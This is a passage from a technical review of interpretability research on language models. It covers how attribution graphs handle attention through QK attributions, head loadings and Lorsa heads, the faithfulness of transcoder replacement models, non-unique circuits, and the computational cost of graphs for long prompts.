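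Replacing all the attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 at once was harder, because errors accumulated from layer to layer. The team had to train the remaining weights on another 16 million tokens, which lowered the model's prediction loss from 3.90 to 3.44. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached a loss of 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens.

That is a large reduction, but the units still vary in what they respond to. The researchers examined six of the most important units in a circuit that completes a range of years with a later date. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names. The researchers caution against assuming that each unit works independently or represents a single concept.

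## Why the graphs do not explain attention

Even a transcoder that copied the MLPs perfectly would not explain attention. Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns in advance, so their graphs show what attention carried from one word to a later one but not why the model drew on the earlier word.

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own attention pattern. Researchers divide a head into a QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and an OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there. The QK circuit compares a query, computed at the position receiving information, with a key, computed at each position the head could draw on, and gives each pair a score. An attribution graph follows the OV circuits and takes the results of the QK circuits as given. It also sums the effects between two features across all heads, so an edge doesn't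 show which heads carried them.

On some prompts, the graphs leave out everything of interest. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features for "Sally", where the name first appears, to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. It shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because the name was in the text, which is obvious from the prompt. Researchers had already explained this behaviour in tiny models made only of attention layers. In those models, certain heads attend to a word because the word before it matches the current one, a mechanism known as induction. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their graph might count as a step backwards.

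The other example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answers "B". The graph traces that answer back to the letter B in the list of options but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers separately found three features that are active on the correct answers to such questions. Interventions showed that these features mattered, but the researchers could still only guess how they affected attention.

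Because the graphs do not explain attention, they can also make an important word look unimportant. When Haiku completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has very little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns.

Ameisen and colleagues write that the limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. Freezing attention is still common, though. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, also freezes it when tracing transcoder circuits.

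### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published Anthropic's remedy in July 2025. It starts from the score a head gives to a pair of positions:

$$s = x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the query and key positions, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. The formula is bilinear, so if either residual stream is a sum of parts, the score splits into a sum as well.

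To get the parts, the team uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the residual stream. An SAE describes the stream at each position as a sum of active features, a constant bias $b$, and an error $e$ that the features fail to capture:

$$x_q = \sum_i a^q_i v_i + b + e_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a^k_j v_j + b + e_k$$

where $a$ is a feature's activity and $v$ its direction in the residual stream. Substituting both into the score gives

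$$\begin{aligned} s = {} & \sum_{i,j} a^q_i a^k_j\, v_i^{T} W_{QK} v_j + \sum_i a^q_i\, v_i^{T} W_{QK}(b+e_k) \\ & + \sum_j a^k_j\,(b+e_q)^{T} W_{QK} v_j + (b+e_q)^{T} W_{QK}(b+e_k) \end{aligned}$$

These terms, called QK attributions, add up exactly to the attention score. Each term in the first sum is what one query feature and one key feature contribute together. A term that pairs the query-side bias with a key feature raises the score for that feature regardless of which features are active at the query position.

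If 200 features are active on each side, one head at one pair of positions has 200 × 200 = 40,000 feature pairs, and the bias and error terms add another 804 terms. A prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 pairs of positions, counting each position with itself, so a single head would have about 200 million feature pairs. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest ones, but they still need to know which heads and positions to examine.

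### Finding the heads behind an edge

For this they calculate head loadings. A head loading is the amount that one head contributes to one edge of the graph. For a source feature $s$ at position $p_s$ and a target feature $t$ at position $p_t$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{T} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

The part in brackets measures how strongly the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. The last factor is how much the head attends from the target's position to the source's. A head can therefore have a low loading because it attended elsewhere or because it copied something irrelevant. For an edge between two positions, a researcher looks up the heads with the highest loadings and reads their QK attributions.

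The formula only works between neighbouring layers, but transcoder features may be many layers apart, and information can pass through a different head at each layer in between. Suppose every layer has 16 heads. At each layer, the information can go through one of them or pass straight up the residual stream, which makes 17 options. Across two layers there are 17² = 289 routes, and across ten there are about 2 trillion, before counting the different positions a route could pass through. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) doesn't help, because it replaces only the MLPs.

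Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then runs from one layer to the next, so it can pass through several heads in parallel but never through a chain of them. They also tried adding features for only the attention layers alongside the transcoder features, but errors built up in the residual stream from layer to layer, and error nodes came to dominate the graph.

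The new graphs explain more about attention, but residual-stream SAEs have the serious drawback of making the graphs less reliable on the MLPs. These SAEs leave the real MLPs in place between the features, so the edges are no longer linear. The researchers have to approximate the MLPs' effect with gradients, which are the rates of change at the values seen on this prompt. They warn that the resulting attributions may be hard to interpret or hold only very close to that prompt.

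### What the attributions found

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, attention works in two steps. At "Sally", a group of heads attends back to the first "Aunt". Nearly all of the attention score comes from query-side features for first names paired with key-side features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." These heads carry to "Sally" the information that the previous token was "Aunt". When Haiku reaches the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

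To test the second step, the team chose heads with high loadings and scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only inside those heads' QK circuits. This affected where the heads attended but not what they would copy. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

With "Aunt Mary Sue", the attention heads combined two separate matches. "Mary" at the end of the prompt matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles matched each other. Pairs that mixed features from the two matches contributed little. Kamath and colleagues call even this description a dramatic oversimplification, because several other kinds of pairs also raised the attention score.

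The researchers found another use of attention in the French prompt for the opposite of "petit" (small), which Haiku completes with "grand" (big). The earlier graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness but did not show what reversed the meaning. Using head loadings, the researchers traced those edges to a small group of attention heads, whose scores depended on "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. When they suppressed the "opposite" features, Haiku predicted synonyms of "petit" such as "faible".

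In the World War II question, "correct answer" features on the key side raise the scores of the heads that fetch the letter. Part of this effect comes from the query-side bias, so these heads always tend to attend to correct answers, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The team tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and, in further runs, adding them to option A or C. They report that these experiments validated the mechanism.

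This explains how Haiku found the letter, but not how it knew the date, which was the original question. The graph connects the "correct answer" features to features for 1945 as the end of the war and to features for "end of World War II" in the question. The trace stops there, because error nodes hide the inputs that come from other tokens.

When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Haiku says "Yes", and when "red" replaces "yellow", it says "No". The researchers expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did. Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing back from "No" led to one for discordant statements. Both received strong inputs from features on "banana", but the differences between those inputs didn't explain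 the different answers.

Pairing "banana" with "yellow" rather than "red" changes which attention heads carry the edges. "Yellow" raises the scores of one group, called concordance heads, and lowers those of another, called discordance heads, while "red" does the opposite. When they attend to "banana", concordance heads write a signal for a match to the residual stream, and discordance heads write one for a mismatch. An ordinary attribution graph can't show this because it merges all heads into one edge.

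The researchers then added one "red" feature and suppressed one "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads, without changing the text of the banana question. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and Haiku's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of even a single head flipped the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took larger changes to the concordance heads, possibly because a statement has to pass several checks to be judged correct, and failing any one of them is enough for a "No".

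The same heads respond to arithmetic. In "18+5=23?", features active at "23" that represent numbers separated by an interval of 5 match the "5" earlier in the sum. This match raises the concordance heads' scores, and replacing 5 with 6 reverses the effect. Again, there was no clear sign that Haiku first calculated the sum. The model seems to check a property that the right answer should have, as a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without multiplying. Kamath and colleagues treat the general account as preliminary. Their evidence for the arithmetic case comes from attention patterns and attributions, without the interventions they ran on the banana prompt.

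The method has since been useful for studying a looser kind of induction. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a head that attends between rhyming words in poetry. When the researchers traced its attention from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream", the leading interactions involved a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, rather than an exact repeated token as in ordinary induction.

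### What the attributions leave out

QK attributions explain a position's attention score, but the attention it receives also depends on the scores of the other positions. The softmax function converts the scores for all available positions into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the correct option has a score of 3 and two wrong options have a score of 1 each. The correct one gets about 79% of the attention. If the wrong options also had a score of 3, the correct one would get 33%, although its own score and the attributions behind it would be the same. Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions for the low-scoring positions too, including negative ones, but someone has to look through them by hand to find what kept the scores down.

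Many models also use rotary embeddings, which change the comparison between query and key depending on the two tokens' positions. Part of the attention score therefore depends on information that isn't in the residual stream, and so isn't in any feature. This probably matters for induction. In a text with several titled names, "Sally" should attend to the nearest title, but a match between "first name" and "title" features doesn't explain why it attends to that title rather than another.

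The "Sally" experiment also required changing many heads, roughly 3% to 10% of those in the model. The researchers suspect that the model compensates, with a head in a later layer starting to attend to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. This is supported by a test in which they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't changing, and then had to change fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. A backup head that does nothing on the normal run has no head loading, so the graph doesn't show it. Compensation also makes it harder to test a graph with interventions, because removing a real edge may barely change the answer.

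Other researchers have tried to explain attention scores without listing every pair of features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for a few low-dimensional parts of the space in which a head compares queries and keys. It finds some in large language models that a person can interpret. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, a method that finds the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another. ACC++ needs only one run of the model and no replacement model, so it doesn't require training SAEs at every layer.

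### Replacing attention with sparse units

Attention heads may be the wrong unit, for the same reason that neurons are often a poor unit in MLPs. If a model spreads one attention operation over several heads, and uses each head for several operations, no single head's QK circuit fully explains the operation. Researchers call this attention superposition.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic report early experiments on the problem and ask readers to treat them like informal remarks at a lab meeting. They first trained a much wider attention layer, with many simple heads, to imitate a real one. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the team couldn't get the training to work well.

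The researchers had more success with multi-token transcoders, in which each feature moves information using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, which is decent evidence for attention superposition. But these features use the original model's patterns, so they can't explain how the patterns arise. The researchers also tried to learn matched pairs of query and key features directly, but had trouble reproducing the patterns with a reasonably small number of active features. Nearly all of the contribution came from about a thousand induction features, no matter how many others they added.

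*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a working replacement for a full attention layer, made of units called Lorsa heads. Each Lorsa head writes in just one direction of the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 of them replace a layer's 32 attention heads, and only the 128 most active contribute at each token. The replacement layer has eight times as many parameters as the original.

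Lorsa layers failed to explain between 11.2% and 12.4% of the variance in the attention output, depending on how the team initialized the QK weights. About half of the Lorsa heads trained on the small model Pythia-160M drew mainly on one original head, and the rest combined two or more. Lorsa heads did about as well as SAE features in an automated test of how well a language model could explain them.

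For "36+62=", for example, three of the finer units, known as Lorsa heads, bring the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three descriptions. Three other heads do the same for 62.

The QK circuits remain the weak point. He and colleagues wanted these to be simple too, but performance dropped sharply when the circuits were smaller than the original ones. Instead, groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share a QK circuit, so it is doubtful that each head can be understood separately. Most of the Lorsa heads were also inactive, and early attempts to find heads in different layers working together, as they do in induction, failed. In the 2026 conference version, He and colleagues report clear circuits in a toy transformer whose parts were all made sparse, a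 much easier test than a commercial model.

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, to which He belongs, has since combined Lorsa heads and transcoder features in one graph. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a tool that makes these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. A user can select an attention unit and see which query features, key features and query-key pairs contributed most to where it attends. The team released the units in April 2026, according to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page. Neuronpedia gives no completeness or replacement scores for the combined graphs, so it is hard to judge whether they explain more of an answer than graphs with frozen attention.

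In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) change the model instead. They give each link between two tokens a gate that is either open or shut, then train the model further to keep as few gates open as possible while holding its prediction loss close to the original level. If performance slips, the pressure to close gates eases automatically.

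| Model | Original loss | Target loss after sparse training | Attention links still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The losses came within 0.01 of the targets. On specific tasks, the circuits needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. When Draye and colleagues built attribution graphs with CLTs, the heads responsible for an edge were much easier to identify in the sparse models. They report that dozens of attention components can affect a single edge in ordinary models.

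However, the new graphs describe the retrained model rather than the original. In Draye and colleagues' toy example of two-digit addition, an ordinary transformer spreads information about each digit over all the token positions, while one trained for sparse attention uses a small, readable circuit. Both get the right answer, so similar performance doesn't imply that retraining preserved the original mechanism. The training passages were also short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo-7B, and a model might need many more links to track a longer text.

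## Whether the graph describes the model's own mechanism

A transcoder is trained to produce the same output as an MLP, whatever steps it takes to get there, so it may not compute that output the way the MLP does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to two programs that sort the same list by different methods. Ameisen and colleagues add that even a CLT with no error on its training text might have learned a different function from the MLPs, and could then go badly wrong on unfamiliar text.

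Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the replacement model works by the same steps as the original. The local replacement model always matches the original's output on the prompt it was built for, so researchers can measure faithfulness only by changing something inside both models and comparing the responses.

### The Copenhagen example

In the 2025 study, the 18-layer model completes the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contains a seven-link path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), features in layer 1 replace the whole path.

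A plausible reason for such chains is that in many models the residual stream grows as it passes through the layers, and the normalisation steps then shrink whatever an early layer wrote relative to the total. To keep "Copenhagen" readable, the model has to keep strengthening it. A graph without the chain is much easier to read, and a missing feature at one link is less likely to make researchers lose track of the path.

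But the simpler CLT graph may misstate the cause. In the per-layer version, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the original model works this way, disturbing the signal halfway through the layers should weaken everything after it. In the CLT's version, the same disturbance would do much less, because the layer-1 features write directly to the later layers. Ameisen and colleagues call the CLT's version unfaithful only to the extent that the original model has the reinforcement seen in the per-layer version, because the seven-link chain is also only a transcoder's approximation of the model.

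### Comparing the two models' responses

Ameisen and colleagues first checked whether the graph identifies the features that matter for the output. On 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in turn and measured how much the original model's output probabilities changed. A feature's total influence through all paths in the graph predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activity.

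They then ran the same test on pairs of features, switching off one feature in the original model and comparing how much each later feature changed with the graph's influence scores. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72, so the graph was fairly good at ranking strong effects above weak ones. The test didn't measure whether the graph predicted the exact size of an effect, because Spearman correlation uses only rankings, or whether a feature would go up or down, because the researchers removed the signs from both sets of numbers.

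The most demanding test compared the whole local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same change to both models at one token position. They tried changes in random directions, changes in the directions that features respond to, and changes to an earlier feature, which they consider the most realistic of the three. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

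A cosine similarity of 0.8 means the responses point about 37 degrees apart. Even if the replacement model's response had the best possible length, that angle would leave an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. So most of the error at this stage probably comes from the direction of the response, although this is a rough calculation from two averages.

The discrepancy grows considerably over further layers. The direction of the response becomes gradually less accurate, at a similar rate for CLTs of all sizes. Its magnitude can be catastrophically wrong, and more so for larger CLTs. The researchers suspect that the fixed normalisation denominators are the cause. The original model rescales the residual stream again after a disturbance, while the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old values.

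Larger CLTs reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately, but they were no more faithful here and showed signs of being slightly less faithful. This is the clearest evidence in the study that better reconstruction doesn't make a CLT match the model's mechanism more closely. Per-layer transcoders didn't solve the problem either. Their responses had similar directions to those of CLTs and less error one layer later, but in the largest versions the errors built up slightly faster.

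All these tests also held the original model's attention patterns fixed. The model might respond quite differently if its attention patterns could change, particularly if other heads compensated for the intervention.

### What constrained patching guarantees

Experiments that suppress a feature in the original model can count its effects twice. Suppose feature A in layer 1 writes to the MLP outputs of layers 1 to 10, and a researcher subtracts its contribution at each layer as the model runs. The subtraction at layer 1 already changes what the real MLPs in later layers compute. Some of A's later contributions may stand for those same computations, so subtracting them too could repeat a change that the first subtraction already caused.

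Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching, the method used in the Dallas experiments. If the chosen range is layers 1 to 5, they calculate in advance what each MLP output in those layers would be with A's contribution changed, and let the MLPs respond normally only after layer 5.

Suppose that in the graph, A activates B in layer 3, B activates C in layer 8, and C raises the probability of the answer. When the researchers suppress A, B's input falls by the amount that A writes in B's direction. The graph's edge from A to B comes from the same multiplication, so the drop and the edge nearly have to agree, whatever the real MLPs would have done. If the range ends at B's layer, they must agree. Only the results for C and the answer depend on how the original model responds.

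Those results also depend on where the range ends. A short range leaves out part of what A writes, while a long one holds the MLPs fixed in the layers where B should pass the effect on. Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range so that B can affect its neighbours, but it relies on the replacement model, and errors build up with each recalculation.

This also affects how to read the correlation of 0.72. In that test, the range ran from the suppressed feature's own layer to two layers above it, a choice the researchers call arbitrary. For pairs of features within those layers, much of the agreement follows from how the test is set up. The correlation combines these pairs with more distant ones, for which the test is informative.

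In the case studies, the researchers had more freedom. They usually tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. They changed whole supernodes instead of single features, and mostly checked whether other supernodes went up or down. They also adjusted the strength of the change. In the prompt about the National Digital Analytics Group, setting the "say _A" supernode to the negative of its normal value barely affected the answer, but an effect appeared at minus five times that value. The supernode has only one feature and acts indirectly, which could explain why a larger change was needed. Still, an experimenter who can choose the layers, features and strength has a good chance of finding some setting that agrees with the graph.

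An addition prompt shows that a graph can correctly predict which digit an intervention will change without predicting the new digit. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph predicts, and the final 8 is what 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have produced a final 2, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into the first result.

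A stricter test would check whether the graph predicts how changing any single feature, at any layer, affects any other feature, which Ameisen and colleagues name as the ideal. For the test to be convincing, researchers would also need to choose the layers and strengths of the changes before the experiment and report every prediction, including the failures. Measurements by Ameisen and colleagues suggest that current graphs would do reasonably well a few layers from the change and much worse further away.

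### A circuit that researchers already knew

Researchers can also test the method on a task whose mechanism they already partly know. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the missing digits should be greater than 11. They found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

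*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, applies a CLT to the same task. Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, made a graph for the 1711 sentence, and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers. The researchers then ran about 100 versions of the sentence with different starting years and measured which years each feature promoted.

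They found features for larger numbers, and these were the most influential group. Finding them didn't require the laborious experiments of the original study. But some worked differently from the neurons. One of the strongest promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it pushed towards 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another had an effect only when the starting year was between 6 and 14, and a third only when it was 11. These look more like entries in a lookup table than a comparison of two numbers.

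Other influential features had no clear counterpart in the earlier work. One promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another promoted even years after odd ones, and in ordinary text it was active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

Goodfire takes the results as evidence that CLTs can discover relevant structure, and as a hint that they may break a mechanism into different pieces. The comparison can't show whether those pieces exist in GPT-2. The team chose its features from one sentence, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many, which may explain why some of the features are narrow. The team also measured each feature's output on its own, and for several features this didn't match the text on which they were most active. The original circuit was also an incomplete description of the model.

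### How training can produce the wrong mechanism

Toy models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can build in the mechanism and then check whether the transcoder recovers it. Olah used a model that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. It needs two simple units per number:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A transcoder trained on random lists found these units. Olah then made about 5% of the training examples the same list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, and the transcoder learned an additional feature:

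$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

This feature recognises the repeated list and produces the answer to it. The original model has no such feature, since it treats every number separately. The sparsity penalty rewards the transcoder for handling the list with one active feature instead of three. Olah found that such features depend on both repetition and pressure for sparsity.

The error becomes visible when one input changes slightly. For example, if $\lambda = 1$, $b = 2$ and only this feature is active, the feature gives 3 − 2 = 1 in each of the first three places on the repeated list, which is correct. If the second number rises to 1.1, the feature gives 1.1 in all three places, although only the second should change.

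The Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with each input, therefore differs between the transcoder and the original. Penalising that difference during training removed the memorising feature but left some other features slightly distorted. Olah presents these results as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real models, where superposition probably adds small effects to the Jacobian that don't correspond to any mechanism.

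He also argues that transcoders can't differ too much from the model's own mechanism, because each one has to reproduce the model's state after a single layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to have the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. This constraint is weaker for a CLT. It must also match the output of every MLP, but it can produce a late layer's output from features in the first layer, skipping the computation in between.

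*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that training encourages cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step routes. For example, a network might take four yes-or-no inputs. Its first layer determines whether the first two inputs differ and whether the last two differ, and its second layer checks that both pairs do. A CLT could have one first-layer feature for each of the 16 combinations of inputs, with each feature writing the correct outputs for both layers. Its reconstruction would be perfect, but its graph would have no second step. The paper shows CLTs making this kind of replacement in a Boolean toy model with a known circuit.

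The sparsity penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues shows where the incentive comes from. For each feature $i$ it adds

$$\lambda \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{dec,i} \rVert\, a_i\big)$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's activity and $\lVert W_{dec,i} \rVert$ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joined length of √4 = 2. Four separate features that each write such a vector to one layer have lengths that add up to 4. The tanh function also levels off, so extra writing by an already strongly active feature costs even less. An early feature that does everything is therefore cheaper than a series of features that represents the steps.

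The paper offers preliminary evidence that, in real language models, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes suggest sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. When they do, at least one explanation must be wrong or incomplete, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

The evidence for single layers is more direct. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Some features were close copies of individual neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In the later layers, these features accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. They reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, and their Jacobians matched the MLP's. The remaining features varied more between training runs and didn't match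 the MLP's Jacobian.

Those remaining features can still be easy to interpret. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase about three-quarters of the time, while neurons almost never were. So a feature may have a clear meaning without corresponding to a step the MLP takes. In the last third of the layers, copies of neurons made up at least 40% of the graph's nodes for all but one transcoder, but in the early layers they made up at most a third. If the Jacobian is a fair test, the early part of a graph is less reliable than the late part, though Olah's point about superposition suggests that some mismatch may be harmless.

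Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that reconstructing MLP outputs more accurately doesn't always preserve the model's predictions better. In Gemma 3 4B, they kept only the most active neurons and trained a simple linear correction to their combined output. This method reproduced the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but came closer to the original model's predictions. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to improve reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

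A more favourable result comes from *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which uses a test model of the same name whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors. It reports that the vectors a transcoder learned were on average 53% more similar to the true ones than those learned by a sparse autoencoder trained on the MLP's output. This supports imitating the MLP's computation instead of just describing its activity, although an MLP built as a sparse sum is also the easiest kind for a transcoder to copy.

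### Several circuits for the same behaviour

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough that every possible explanation could be listed. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different parts of the network could compute XOR without error on their own, and each part had more than one valid interpretation.

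Interventions didn't remove the ambiguity. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms for XOR by checking whether changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect as changing the matching neurons, much as the Dallas experiment swapped Texas for California. Both passed perfectly, and each could be matched to several different sets of neurons.

Nobody can list every explanation in a large model, but there are signs that large models have the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative circuits are common in real language models when the model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. The method of intervention also matters, since setting neurons to zero and replacing their activity with values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

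The choice of prompts can also change the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews work on a standard task where the model must name the person receiving something. Different wordings of the task led to systematically different circuits. Some researchers have found that such circuits are different views of one computation. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits weren't functionally interchangeable.

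This evidence applies only partly to attribution graphs. Many of these studies search for a part of the model that is sufficient for a task, and there may be several such parts because the model has several ways to do the task. The Dallas graph, for example, includes both a two-step route and a shortcut, and a search for one sufficient circuit could return either. Attribution graphs don't involve such a search, since the transcoder and the prompt determine the edges, which are then calculated. Ambiguity enters before this calculation, when training produces one of many sets of features that would reconstruct the MLPs about equally well, and after it, when a person prunes and groups the features.

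### Graphs as hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee a graph is faithful to the original model. They treat the graph as a hypothesis about the mechanism, which researchers then test in the original model. On this view, the method is valuable if it produces good hypotheses, even when parts of the replacement model are wrong.

This is a strong reply for the claims they test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), though it criticizes treating a replacement model as the original, notes that the features in the Dallas experiment belong to the transcoder but the effect appears in the original model's output. If Haiku answers "Sacramento" after the swap, the features have some real connection to how it answers, however the transcoder arrived at them. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similarly practical standard, under which an explanation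 doesn't have to be unique as long as it supports prediction or control.

A graph is not evidence of a mechanism until someone has tested it experimentally. The experiments take further work and confirm only what they test. The Sacramento result, for example, supports one step in the graph but doesn't confirm the hundreds of individual edges around it.

Testing also cannot make up for hypotheses that the graph never suggests. If a CLT has replaced a chain of reasoning with a single early feature, its graph gives researchers no reason to look for the missing steps. They might confirm that the early feature affects the answer and still wrongly believe that the model recalled the answer from memory. This is the most important mistake to avoid when studying whether a model worked something out or remembered it.

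## What happens as prompts and inferences get longer

A task can be long because the prompt runs to thousands of tokens, because the answer takes many steps of inference within one forward pass (a single run through the model's layers that produces one token), or because the model writes thousands of tokens itself. A long prompt makes the attribution graph bigger, a long inference makes the paths through it longer, and a long output requires more graphs. Written reasoning requires more graphs and also makes them bigger, because each token the model writes is added to the input for the next one.

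### Long prompts

Before pruning, a graph has a node for every feature active at every token position. Claude 3.5 Haiku's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) averaged 235 active features per token, so a prompt of 50 tokens gives about 11,750 of these nodes. Among $n$ nodes there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs that an edge might connect. A prompt that is ten times longer therefore has ten times as many nodes but about a hundred times as many pairs:

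| Prompt length | Active features | Pairs of features | Storage at two bytes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 11,750 | 69 million | 0.14 GB |
| 500 tokens | 117,500 | 6.9 billion | 14 GB |
| 5,000 tokens | 1,175,000 | 690 billion | 1,380 GB |

The numbers of pairs are upper bounds, because an edge can only run from one feature to another in a later layer, at the same token position or a later one. If features were spread evenly over layers and positions, this would rule out about half the pairs. At 5,000 tokens, the remaining edges would still take about 690 gigabytes, and an H100 processor typically has 80 gigabytes of memory.

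Computing time also grows with the length of the text. For each node, Ameisen and colleagues run a backward pass, which works back through the model to find what fed into that node. They report that computing time is proportional to the number of active features, but each pass also takes longer on a longer text. A text with 100 times as many tokens would need 100 times as many passes, each over about 100 times as much text, so the total computation would be roughly 10,000 times greater. Computing time was a constraint even on short texts, and the team limited its evaluation of the graphs to 260 prompts for that reason.

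For longer prompts, researchers sometimes build only part of the graph. The algorithm starts at the output, finds the nodes with the most influence on it, and computes the inputs to those nodes. It then updates its estimates of influence and repeats these steps until it has explored a set number of nodes. It counts any unexplored node as an error. This limits the computation required, but it works best when the answer depends on a few strong causes. If the answer depends on small cues spread across hundreds of tokens, the algorithm may leave most of them unexplored.

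The replication on open models gives another reason why the unpruned graphs need to be large. Lindsey and colleagues compared two ways to get a graph of a given size, either training transcoders with few active features or allowing more features and pruning harder. They estimate that replacement scores are best when the transcoders have about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph will keep, so the computer has to handle many more nodes than a person will read.

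How many nodes a person does read depends on the pruning threshold. For the short prompt about an invented security group, each gain in completeness takes more nodes than the one before:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes to read | Completeness | Extra nodes per 0.01 of completeness gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 | |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 25 |

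If each node took a minute to read, the smallest graph would take 27 minutes and the largest almost four hours. The reader then has to sort the nodes into supernodes. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) call this step "time-intensive" in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* and try to have a language model do it.

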